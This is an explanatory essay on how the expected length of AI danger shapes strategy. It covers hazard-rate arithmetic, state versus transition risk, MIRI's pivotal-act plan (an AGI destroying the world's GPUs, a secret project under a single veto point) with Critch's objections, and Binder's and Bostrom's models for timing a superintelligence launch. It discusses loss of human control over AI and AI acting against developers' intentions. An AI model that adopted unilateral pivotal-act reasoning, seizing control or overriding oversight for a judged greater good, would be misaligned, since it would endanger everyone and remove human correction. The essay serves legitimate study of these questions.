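# One-time exit or permanent vigilance: how the expected length of AI danger changes strategy

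## What it would mean for AI danger to end

Advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. People might permanently lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, or a small group might use such systems to kill or subjugate everyone else. Those who take this seriously disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is and how long the danger will last. Some expect the danger to last for years or decades and then end, once somebody has taken a decisive step, built a trustworthy superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) or reached a lasting political settlement. Others expect that people will have to manage the danger for as long as the technology exists.

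Two people can agree exactly on how dangerous AI will be next year and still want different policies because they disagree about whether the danger can end. Someone who thinks it can may accept a large risk now to end it, while someone who thinks it is permanent has no such reason to take that risk. Comparing their plans requires a few ideas from the general study of risk.

### Hazard rate and cumulative risk

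The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Economists have long used it for environmental disasters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies it to an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The hazard rate added up over time is the cumulative risk, H, and the probability of catastrophe over that time is 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent.

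For small totals the probability is almost the same as H. For larger ones it falls behind, because a world that has already had its catastrophe cannot have it again. A constant hazard of 1 percent a year adds up to H = 1 over a century, and 1 − e^(−1) is about 63 percent. The same arithmetic for other rates and spans:

| Hazard per year | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
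| 1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

Whether a hazard is tolerable depends on how long it lasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested as an example that each leading AI company should expose the world to no more than 1 percent existential risk a month. Even for a single company, that cap would allow a 70 percent chance of catastrophe over ten years, so it can only be meant for a short emergency.

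The same group has a worked example in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during that period. That corresponds to a total hazard of H = 1.39, or an average of nearly 8 percent a month. At 1 percent a year, the same total would take 139 years to build up. These inputs are judgments, because nobody has measured an AI hazard rate, and the formula only keeps them consistent with one another.

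### State risk and transition risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made prominent the distinction between state risks and transition risks, which the book calls step risks. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, uses asteroids as an example. If nobody can deflect them, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. A transition risk comes from moving from one condition to another, and it generally does not depend on how long the move takes.

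A patient can face both an ongoing risk and a one-time risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes someone with advanced coronary artery disease. Left untreated, the disease carries a small daily risk of death that accumulates over time. Bypass surgery carries a much larger risk over a few hours, but a patient who survives it can expect years of better health. Bostrom writes m0 for the yearly hazard before such a transition and m1 for the hazard that remains after a successful one. In his paper, these are an individual's chances of dying from any cause. The same symbols can also describe a civilisation, with m0 as the background hazard, m1 as the residual hazard and x as the one-off risk of the transition between them.

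The hazard formula puts both kinds of risk on one scale. A gamble with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe leaves a 90 percent chance of survival, which corresponds to H = 0.105. A state risk of 0.2 percent a year takes about 53 years to reach that total, so the gamble reduces the chance of survival as much as 53 years of waiting. The gamble may also lower the annual risk that follows, while a society that has waited 53 years still faces a 0.2 percent risk the next year. Whether the gamble is worth taking depends largely on how far m1 lies below m0.

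The EA Forum entry calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) likewise expects total risk to spike when somebody creates the first superintelligent system. Risk would then stop rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the system is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what people want, and prevents every further catastrophe. McAleese argues from definitions that an aligned system is not itself a danger and that a superintelligent one is powerful enough to remove other dangers. Even if that is right, the argument leaves open whether anyone will build a system that fits both definitions, and whether its owners or their rivals would let it remove those other dangers.

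Gan argues that AI poses both kinds of risk. State hazard builds up each month a model of a given capability is in use, because the longer a deployed model runs, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Each gain in capability adds step hazard, because developers are training a model whose properties nobody yet knows. Slowing development therefore spreads the same step hazard over more months and adds state hazard, unless people use the time to make the models safer. A pause prevents new step hazard while it lasts, but existing models keep adding state hazard.

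The transition to superintelligence may also not be a single event. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that it could happen through a continuous, distributed process of small advances and deployments, though he thinks the lessons of the simpler model should carry over. But the difference matters a good deal for how long the danger lasts. If there are ten small steps a year, each with a 0.1 percent chance of disaster, the transition risk is hard to distinguish from a state risk of 1 percent a year, and it ends only when the steps stop.

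### The time of perils and existential security

The hope that humanity could pass safely through a dangerous period is older than the current worry about AI. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined many planets on which intelligent life discovers science and, almost at once, the means to destroy itself. In his account, some civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive what he called the time of perils, while the rest perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit's related idea of the "hinge of history" holds that people now alive live at an unusually influential time.

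*High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) turns Sagan's passage into a testable hypothesis that existential risk (the risk of extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) stays high for several centuries, then drops to a low level if humanity survives. The claims that risk is high and that it will fall need separate evidence, and writers do not always mean both. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) uses "time of perils" only for a jump in the yearly risk from engineered pandemics, and treats whether later science would reduce that risk as a separate question. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) uses the stronger version, describing a once-in-history period in which civilisation will "secure stability or perish".

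The second claim greatly affects how long humanity can expect to survive. In the simplest of Thorstad's models, a constant risk of 20 percent per century gives humanity an expected future of four more centuries. If the risk is instead 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century after that, the expected future is about 640 centuries. If the 20 percent risk lasts ten centuries before falling, the figure is about 110. Nearly all of the expected future in these last two cases comes from the assumption that the danger ends, which Thorstad thinks is poorly supported.

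A version of Sagan's picture circulates among the people building AI. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", and imagines a civilisation that makes it through to adulthood. The metaphor implies that the danger is temporary, since people grow out of adolescence.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives the fullest account of what would follow the period of danger. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) expects that over the next few centuries humanity will either act decisively to protect itself or, in all likelihood, permanently lose its long-term potential. Interviewed by Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, he compared the period to a walk along a narrow ledge and said he thought it was the most dangerous that humanity would ever face. He calls the state that would follow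 existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low", but the term does not imply that humanity will reach it.

Existential risk must keep falling or stay extremely low for humanity to have a good chance of a very long future. *What is existential security* (Aird 2020) includes a numerical example from Ord's book. If humanity reduced the risk to 1 percent per century and held it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average, a small fraction of what should be possible. If it instead cut the risk by a tenth every century, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent and so on, it would have a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, because the risks add up to only about 10 percent however long the series runs. Aird points out that a constant risk would also be enough if it were tiny. A risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to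 about 1 percent over a trillion years.

Ord thinks the risk per century can keep falling without ever greater effort. Some work, such as founding institutions that watch for new risks, protects many centuries at once, and the supply of new dangerous technologies may run out. Still, even after his secure society has got past the worst, it keeps noticing new risks and handling them as soon as they arise.

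### Exit and permanent management

Ord writes about existential risk from every source. For AI alone, two terms mark the ends of a range. An *exit* is an event or process after which the yearly risk of AI catastrophe stays close to zero without exceptional effort. *Permanent management* is the expectation that AI danger will not end, so people must keep it low year after year. McAleese, citing Ord, puts the existential risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which gives a benchmark for "close to zero". Humanity lived with similar odds for most of its history without doing anything about them. A commercial airliner is also very safe, but only because inspectors, controllers and mechanics go to work every day. Low AI risk is therefore a sign of an exit only if the risk would stay low after the effort stopped.

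The mathematician John von Neumann's 1955 article "Can We Survive Technology?" is an early statement of a view near the management end. As Clancy recounts it, von Neumann doubted that anybody could suppress the harmful technologies and keep the useful ones, and thought secrecy might last perhaps five years. Clancy summarizes his advice as, more or less, to muddle through and adapt.

AI danger could also fall between these extremes, lasting a long time but eventually ending. The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in EA Forum's *Time of perils*, thinks it quite likely that the rate of existential catastrophe approaches zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. His reasons, as listed there, include settlements in space, aligned AI that blocks misaligned AI, and AI police that could enforce a treaty for billions of years. Shulman therefore expects an exit, but perhaps not one that anybody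 now alive will see, so his view may imply much the same conduct for this century's institutions as von Neumann's. The AI police also don't fit neatly within the definition of an end to danger, because guarding a treaty for billions of years takes a great deal of effort, even if no human has to make it.

People often conflate whether the danger can end, when it would end and who would end it. Stopping AI development would not necessarily end it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe that halting technological progress is perfectly safe only if no risky technology exists yet, and that further progress can lower risk by supplying protective technology or by making societies rich enough to pay for more safety. Expecting the danger to end in five years and expecting it to end in three centuries are both beliefs in an exit, but they have little else in common.

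The political disagreement is about who would end the danger. In McAleese's account, an aligned superintelligence would. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* sets out a similar argument, in which aligned AI makes civilisation robust to later threats by letting it spread beyond Earth. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has written of a single actor ending the "acute risk period" with one large act. Ord looks to humanity as a whole and the institutions it builds, while Shulman's list doesn't specify an actor. Two people who both expect an exit within twenty years can therefore be opponents if one wants the leading company to bring it about and the other wants a treaty body to do so.

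How long the danger is expected to last can change which project a planner funds. Suppose two planners both put the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent a year while the danger lasts, and each can afford one of two projects. A crash programme would halve the annual risk for five years and then run out of money. A permanent inspectorate would take ten years to build and would then cut the annual risk by four-fifths for good. A planner who expects five dangerous years chooses the crash programme, because it lowers the total chance of catastrophe from 4.9 percent to 2.5 percent, while the inspectorate would open after the danger had passed. A planner who expects two hundred dangerous years chooses the inspectorate, because it lowers the total chance from 86.5 percent to 38 percent, while the crash programme lowers it only to 86.1 percent.

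## Ending the danger with one decisive act

The crash programme in that example only halved the danger for five years. Some people hope for a project that would end the danger outright, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave the fullest public account of how one might succeed.

### Working backwards from a good future

MIRI published its reasoning in a fundraising appeal in December 2017. It started from the outcome it wanted, asked how that outcome would most likely come about, and repeated the question until it reached something people could already work on. The resulting eight steps run from the goal back to the present (MIRI, 2017). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can match or outdo people across most intellectual work.

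1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future would be and brings it about. MIRI thought nobody could yet say much about that future, and that anyone who rushed to lock in a favourite version would make catastrophic mistakes.
2. To avoid rushing, humanity needs a stable period in which to gain knowledge and better judgment, and perhaps to solve the alignment problem for AI systems that act with full autonomy.
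3. Before a stable period can begin, somebody has to end the acute risk period, the span in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe and nothing yet reliably prevents it.
4. Ending it takes a risk-mitigating technology. MIRI thought several future technologies could do the job.
5. The likeliest way to get one soon enough is to have AGI do the engineering. These AGI systems would be task-based, meaning that they would carry out a fairly small set of concrete scientific and engineering jobs. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the danger.
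6. The developers therefore need a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with just enough capability for those jobs.
7. To build one, a project needs a technological lead long enough to spend a substantial amount of time on safety (MIRI's 7a). Its developers also need to understand, while they are still building the system, which problems each part of it is solving and how the parts interact (7b).
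8. Developers can have that understanding only if leading researchers steer early towards kinds of AI that people can understand and align. With most other approaches, MIRI expected that aligning a finished system would take years of extra work.

MIRI aimed its research at the last of these steps and hoped to pass the results to whoever built AGI. It called the list the "mainline" success scenario, meaning the way success would probably come about if it came at all, and added in a footnote that less likely routes still deserved some of the world's resources. Even the most likely scenario can be improbable. If each of the seven answers below the first line had an 80 percent chance of being right, all seven would be right about 21 percent of the time. MIRI gave no such odds, but it said that no existing project met all the conditions in 7a.

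MIRI's "minimal aligned AGI" is an AGI with the bare minimum of capabilities. MIRI added a note to clarify that the phrase doesn't mean "minimally aligned AGI", and that developers should make alignment their top priority and over-engineer the system for safety. MIRI expected alignment to be very hard and every extra capability to make it harder. An AI that can design one kind of device gives its developers fewer things to get right than one that can also run a company and manipulate its customers. Developers still need to design a weak system carefully, because they may misjudge how capable it is.

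### The pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, uses the term "pivotal act" for an action that would end the acute risk period. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that somebody has to perform one because the ability to build dangerous AI will spread. He supposes that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others can too, and that weaker and weaker actors follow as chips multiply and researchers publish better methods. If all the powerful actors hold back, they gain time, but the danger returns unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere. Building a safe, weak AI doesn't help either. He compares it to a sponge, which is safe but can't stop a careless rival from destroying the world six months later.

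Under the hazard formula, the yearly hazard rises with the number of actors able to build such a system. Suppose, for illustration, that each actor has a 10 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. With one actor the yearly hazard is 0.105. With six it is 0.63, which means a 47 percent chance of catastrophe every year. Almost any gamble that would end such a hazard looks attractive. Yudkowsky writes that he would accept an AGI that carried out the pivotal task with a slightly lower than even chance of killing more than a billion people. At the six-actor rate, even a gamble with a 50 percent chance of extinction would be no riskier than waiting about thirteen months. The comparison holds only if rivals will be that capable and that careless, and if nothing milder would stop them.

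Yudkowsky's stock example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". In it, an AGI builds nanomachines (microscopic robots) that find and destroy the world's graphics processing units, the chips on which developers train and run most advanced AI. He does not propose doing this. He thinks nanomachines operating in the open would be needlessly difficult to align, and he calls the example a "mild overestimate" of the power a pivotal act requires.

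He chose such an alarming example partly because every pivotal act he knows of is something people can't respectably propose in public. This one lets him convey the scale of the task and still truthfully say he doesn't want to carry it out. He also uses it to test alignment proposals, asking whether each would work on a system able to shut down every GPU in the world. Many fail, he says, because the system either could not do anything so powerful or would no longer be easy to align. But readers cannot judge the acts he considers more feasible, because he does not describe them.

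The argument depends mostly on Yudkowsky's claim that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning that no AI could be both too weak to be dangerous and strong enough to keep every other developer from destroying the world a year later. People can't stop all the other projects by themselves, because those projects have people of similar ability who don't want to stop. They would need an AI that can do things its operators could not work out for themselves, and Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear core that melts down unless its design actively prevents it. He has no proof that a weak pivotal act is impossible, but he argues that people have searched for one without success and that there was never any reason to expect one.

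In its strict sense, "pivotal act" covers only actions that make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, complained that people were stretching the term to cover anything that delays AGI for a few years. The strict definition is meant to stop researchers from calling any useful work pivotal. An AI that proved theorems might help alignment by advancing mathematics, but many other things help too, so it would not qualify. An AI that uploaded human researchers, running working copies of their minds on computers, would qualify, because the world would otherwise have no uploads, and the uploaded researchers could then give alignment decades or centuries of unhurried work. A delay can still qualify if somebody has a plan for using it. A commenter under Raemon's post gave the example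 of a second plan that succeeds if humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives, in which case a six-year delay is enough.

### How such a project would have to run

Anyone who expects one act to end the danger has reason to run an AI project very differently from an ordinary company or public agency. Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in November 2017, describes what he thought a good project would need.

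He argued for secrecy because he expected that, just before the act, the developers would spend at least a year with an AGI they could not yet trust with the pivotal task. Anyone else who got hold of the code during that time could remove the safeguards, run it at full power and destroy the world at once. Even a leak of the main ideas might let a rival build an unsafe version with a tenth of the labour. He therefore wanted the code on machines with no outside connection, guards in the server room and government-style vetting of staff, who would see only the information they needed. He also wanted a board that would not object to the technical leaders keeping a way to erase the disks, in case the board suddenly decided to release the AI to the public.

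He thought an adequate project should be able to get things done two years before anyone else. That lead is especially valuable to someone planning a pivotal act, because it only has to last until the act is over. It is less useful to someone who expects the danger to continue for a century, since rivals will catch up with most of the century still to go.

Decision-making would be highly concentrated, and would remain so after the act. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the first task-based AGI is too weak to defend itself against a true superintelligence, so its operators must prevent anyone from building one. Every use of superhuman AI would then pass through "a single effective veto point". He did not want governments to hold that veto, and he ruled out any project answerable to Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin or the United Nations Security Council. He called a single global project with trustworthy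 leadership "unrealistic", and warned that people who tried to create one would only add another reckless competitor.

By this description, the risk after a pivotal act would stay low only with great effort. Yudkowsky expected safe operation of the first AGI to take "a continuing major effort at supervision", while a central authority watched everyone else. The exit would come later, if people used the stable period to solve the rest of the problem. This view therefore also requires a period of very strict management, though its holders expect that period to end.

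MIRI's chain contains little about how that period would work, including who would govern, for how long, and how the holders of the veto would give it up. The omission follows from the belief, because if people will have more time and better judgment after the act, they can design institutions better than anyone can now, and any effort spent designing them early is taken away from the act itself. Yudkowsky did fear that the people holding the veto could ruin the future permanently, for instance by denying civil rights to digital minds, and he wanted them to have a firm commitment to the common good and real moral humility. But this safeguard depends mainly on the character of the people in command, and he saw outside authorities mostly as a threat to it.

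### Critch's objections

The AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets every project continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system that causes it. But he rejects the conclusion that the first group with a safe AGI should use it to shut down the others by force, whether through hacking, physical sabotage, mass propaganda or threats.

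In the first of two posts from 2022, Critch argued that the harm begins as soon as an institution intends such an act. It must hire people who will accept a highly adversarial stance towards the rest of the world, and other institutions will become reluctant to work with it. The feeling of "us against the world" also weakens as the staff grows. New employees with ordinary opinions start to look like people who might betray the plan, and distrust spreads inside the organisation. If the team ever gets a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves or shut it down.

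Planning such an act also changes how rivals behave. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, describes a laboratory that plans to burn the world's GPUs. Other laboratories fear that it will destroy the world by mistake, so they hurry to perform a pivotal act first. The first laboratory's chief executive also has reason to worry that an employee willing to violate property rights and national borders for the greater good might walk out with a copy of the AGI and use it against the company.

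If Critch is right, the earlier arithmetic is incomplete because it treats the danger from rivals as fixed. Suppose that fear of a pivotal act makes each of the six actors less careful and raises its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 10 to 15 percent. The combined chance would then rise from 47 to 62 percent a year. The world would face that extra risk in every year of preparation, even if the act never took place.

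Critch also thinks the case for a pivotal act overlooks outside help. A company will probably develop other startling capabilities before it reaches AGI, and it can show these to influential, neutral people who had not believed them possible. Those people can then help bring in regulation. Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, but he objects to AGI developers planning and building them.

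In his second post, Critch offers an alternative, which he calls a pivotal outcome. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. The devices would use non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, bursts of energy that knock out electronics. The system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and what Critch calls a pivotal process if several states and companies each built a part and installed the devices in their own jurisdictions.

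Critch considers the process safer because it can change the world piece by piece. He also thinks it would be easier in practice, since it would not keep alarming other people about a unilateral takeover or require a laboratory staffed by people who think like villains. He admits that it involves very difficult coordination problems, and he doesn't predict that humanity will solve them. He agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak pivotal act exists, but he sees the danger of any act strong enough to work as a reason for no single actor to attempt it.

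### The defenders' answers

Yudkowsky replied under the second post that the immune system sounded mild only because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would operate the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" in order "to be frank about these things being scary". Another commenter thought non-nuclear pulse weapons still relied on explosive warheads, which would make the network much like a set of missiles. The commenter also asked what would happen if the suspected AI were in China or Russia.

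These replies weaken the example more than the general idea. Critch had said the example needed a lot more detail, and a coalition of states can restrain its members in ways that a lone laboratory cannot. But Yudkowsky is right that spreading the work among many institutions doesn't remove the coercion. If stopping every rogue AI requires universal monitoring and the use of force, a pivotal process has to include both.

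Other defenders said they had considered outside help but thought it unlikely to arrive. One pointed out that assigning the job to the United Nations achieves nothing if nobody can persuade the United Nations to care. Another argued that careful projects already work more slowly than careless ones, so each extra round of consultation makes it more likely that a careless one finishes first. The same commenter distinguished an action that is unlikely to cause harm from one that is unlikely to be *followed* by harm. When the US Food and Drug Administration blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it prevented some harm from the tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a laboratory that refuses to perform a pivotal act may avoid causing harm itself while somebody else destroys the world.

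In the comments on Raemon's post, one critic argued that people rarely make complex systems safe through heroic acts. Engineers protect a nuclear power plant by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence that keep one failure from causing another. A heroic team of firefighters might save the plant one day, but most of its safety comes from the other measures. The critic also challenged readers to name any pivotal act from the past three billion years.

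MIRI's Rob Bensinger answered that these objections were too general to be very informative about AGI. He called AGI a world-historical novelty with its own causal dynamics, so he considered the rarity of past pivotal acts weak evidence about whether AGI requires one. A rule of thumb that heroism seldom matters doesn't identify the exceptions, and in his words "you just die if you over-rely on the heuristic". The critic replied that heroism can obviously make a big difference, and that the claim was only about where most safety comes from.

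Bensinger is right that a historical average cannot settle the matter. But if the past is a poor guide to AGI, it is also a poor guide to whether an unprecedented intervention would work on the first attempt, as a pivotal act must. One sceptic in these exchanges gave a planned pivotal act a 2 to 5 percent chance of turning out to be the solution, while a defender thought that most of humanity's hope lay in somebody performing one. The defender added that even people who prefer a pivotal process should not make pivotal acts shameful to discuss, because humanity would then be unprepared if it needed one.

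### What became of the programme

In 2017 MIRI began a research programme to find foundations for AI that would be easier to align. It wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments used to train nearly all of today's leading systems. MIRI kept most of the work confidential by default, consistent with its view of the danger.

Three years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work, and they had been moving too slowly for the time they thought was left. Soares did not know whether the team had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Since MIRI published little of the work, outsiders can hardly tell either. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025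 fundraiser* (2025), an employee gave the personal view that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

This failure doesn't refute the argument for a pivotal act. MIRI had argued that success would probably require a well-understood, aligned AGI. Its difficulty in working towards one made success look less likely, but didn't make such an AGI any less necessary. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky still held that somebody must perform a pivotal act, but argued that humanity was not on course to build an AI that could do it safely.

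MIRI then turned to governments. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it had long placed more hope in a technical solution because a worldwide agreement was so obviously difficult. By 2023 it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, while the public and policymakers were taking the risk of extinction more seriously than it had expected. It made policy and communications its priorities and sought an international halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI, which is also the aim of the treaty it now proposes. MIRI thought these efforts "very unlikely to save us" but considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to work. Soares and Yudkowsky had come to believe that people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before they attempt technical alignment at all. A colleague, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed with the new priorities and argued that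 in the medium to long term MIRI could contribute more through research.

MIRI kept the goal of an exit after this change, and still wrote of a possible megaproject "aimed at ending the acute risk period". But it now looked to many governments to act together, which is much closer to Critch's pivotal process than to a secretive laboratory with a two-year lead. Some writers still discuss the single act. *Pivotal Acts*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, includes one from October 2024 doubting that shutting down all rival projects would gain much time, and one from August 2025 proposing what its author considers a better version of the idea.

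## When a temporary rise in risk is worth accepting

Yudkowsky's case for gambling on a pivotal act assumed that waiting was extremely dangerous. Most people who weigh such gambles think waiting is much safer than he assumed. For them, how large a one-off risk is worth taking depends on how fast further research would shrink that risk and how much danger would remain afterwards.

### The best moment to launch

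Damon Binder worked out a simple version of this calculation in 2021, in what Bostrom calls a "minimalist timing model". Humanity faces a background hazard m0 from nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics, malicious AI systems and other threats. It can launch a superintelligence t years from now, at a time of its choosing. The launch carries a one-off extinction risk x, but if it succeeds, the system protects humanity from every later threat and the hazard falls to zero. The chance of surviving for good is the chance of lasting until the launch times the chance that the launch succeeds:

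survival = e^(−m0 × t) × (1 − x)

Waiting makes the first factor smaller and the second larger, because researchers use the time to make the launch safer. Suppose their work cuts x by a fraction s each year. Another year of waiting then improves the odds at launch by about s × x. It costs about m0 × (1 − x), the chance that something else destroys humanity that year when the launch would have succeeded. Humanity should wait while the gain is larger than the cost. They are equal when

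x = m0 / (m0 + s)

With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year and safety work that cuts the launch risk by 10 percent a year, the formula gives 0.001 / 0.101, so the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to about 1 percent. Launching at 8 percent would be a mistake, because another year of work would remove 0.8 percentage points of launch risk and add only 0.09 points of background risk. If the background hazard is 1 percent a year, the best time comes much sooner, when the launch risk has fallen to about 9 percent.

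Suppose the launch risk today is 20 percent. At the lower background hazard, humanity should wait about 30 years before launching, which lowers its total chance of extinction to 3.9 percent. At the higher background hazard, it should wait less than 8 years, which lowers it only to 16 percent.

If the background hazard never falls towards zero, humanity should eventually launch, however risky the launch is, because a lasting hazard is certain to destroy humanity in the end. The wait should also have a limit. If the hazard is 0.2 percent a year, waiting 53 years is as dangerous as launching today at a 10 percent risk, so nobody facing that launch risk should plan to wait longer, even if waiting would make the launch perfectly safe.

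Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. But the result depends on a successful launch ending all danger for good. The model also treats every surviving future as equally good and leaves out futures worse than extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model a similar trade for economic growth as a whole, with fewer of these simplifications.

### Why frightened actors accept more

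Most people and governments care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government that fears nuclear attack might put its own hazard near 1 percent a year even in fairly peaceful times, while the hazard to humanity is 0.1 percent a year. By Binder's formula, it would launch at a risk of 9 percent, about 22 years before the risk fell to the 1 percent that is best for humanity. It could do this without misjudging the odds, because it gets protection from its enemy and shares the launch risk with billions of people who do not have that enemy.

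Binder concluded, uncomfortably, that safety research can raise the chance of extinction by prompting a government to launch too early. Suppose the launch risk is 12 percent, which is too high even for the frightened government. Researchers then publish a technique that cuts the risk to 8 percent, and the government launches at once. If it had waited until the risk reached 1 percent, humanity's total chance of extinction would have been about 3 percent. But without the technique, ordinary progress would have lowered the risk to 9 percent within three years, and the government would have launched then. The technique therefore does harm only if somebody would have used those three years to restrain the government.

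Self-interest also limits how much risk a state will accept. In the game described in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), each state's best response is to pause if the risk of catastrophe exceeds a threshold, which depends on the capability gap between the rivals. Based on surveys of AI researchers, the paper estimates a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, which includes permanent loss of human control as well as extinction. At a launch risk of 15 percent, the frightened government in Binder's model would also wait, for about five years. Fear for its own survival gives a government a reason to go ahead only if it believes that the risk is fairly low or that a rival will launch anyway.

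### A patient who will die without the operation

In a working paper on the timing of superintelligence, which was circulating by February 2026, Bostrom uses the same kind of calculation as Binder, but to find what gives people who are already alive the longest and best lives rather than what gives humanity the best chance of surviving. Bostrom takes a person-affecting standpoint, as opposed to an impersonal one, which also counts everybody who might be born later.

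From that standpoint, doing nothing is also dangerous, since about 170,000 people die every day. Yudkowsky and Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He rejects the popular comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette goes home unharmed. He compares it instead to heart surgery for a patient who will die without it.

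His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. At a constant yearly hazard, life expectancy is one divided by the hazard, so a person can expect 1/m0 more years without superintelligence and 1/m1 years after a successful launch. The launch succeeds with probability 1 − x. If q0 and q1 stand for the quality of life before and after, launching gives a person more expected life, adjusted for quality, when

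x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Bostrom puts remaining life expectancy without superintelligence at 40 years, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. He supposes that after a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. This comparison doesn't count any improvement in the quality of life.

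Nearly all of that tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400-year figure. If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if those years were also twice as good. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, since a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infectious diseases. In an online discussion of the paper, he agreed that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate the point.

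These hazards are personal death rates, not extinction risks. An m0 of 2.5 percent a year comes mostly from ageing and disease, and it would be about the same if humanity faced no risk of extinction. In Binder's model, m0 is the chance that everyone dies, and in his main example it is 25 times smaller.

The two models otherwise share the same mathematics. When Bostrom allows for waiting, he finds that the best moment to launch is when x = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + s), which becomes Binder's formula if m1 is zero. If safety improves by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's numbers lead to a launch at about 19 percent risk, compared with 1 percent in Binder's main example. Nearly all of this difference arises because Bostrom counts ordinary deaths as part of the danger of waiting.

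### How long the patient should wait

The 97 percent figure applies only when the alternative is never to launch, and the 19 percent figure applies when people can launch later instead. If safety is improving, someone who faces a 90 percent risk today should usually wait, even though an immediate launch would be better than none. Bostrom's basic model gives these waiting times, before any allowance for the quality of life or for people caring less about the distant future:

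| Yearly cut in launch risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | none | none | 17 years |
| 1% | none | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

The paper prints 14.3 years where the table has 31. A commenter who rebuilt the model caught the error, and the paper's own formula gives 31. The longest waits come when the risk is high and safety improves slowly. Waits are shorter when progress is rapid, because the risk soon falls enough to stop waiting, and when there is almost no progress, because waiting then barely reduces the risk while people go on dying.

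Bostrom then considers discounting and quality of life. Many people care less about distant years, and a discount rate of 3 percent a year reduces the value of a very long life. For a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, discounting changes the advice from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the advice is again to launch at once. The recommendations depend too much on matters of taste to set a launch date.

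A large enough prize doesn't justify every risk. With a 3 percent discount rate and safety improving by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's formula rules out an immediate launch at any risk above about 34 percent, even if life afterwards would be infinitely good. A better prize gives people more reason to make sure they survive to enjoy it, and waiting improves their chances. He also considers people who dislike gambling with their lives. If they start from a risk of 50 percent or more, they still launch once it has fallen to about 21 percent, or to about 4 percent if safety improves by half each year.

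### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

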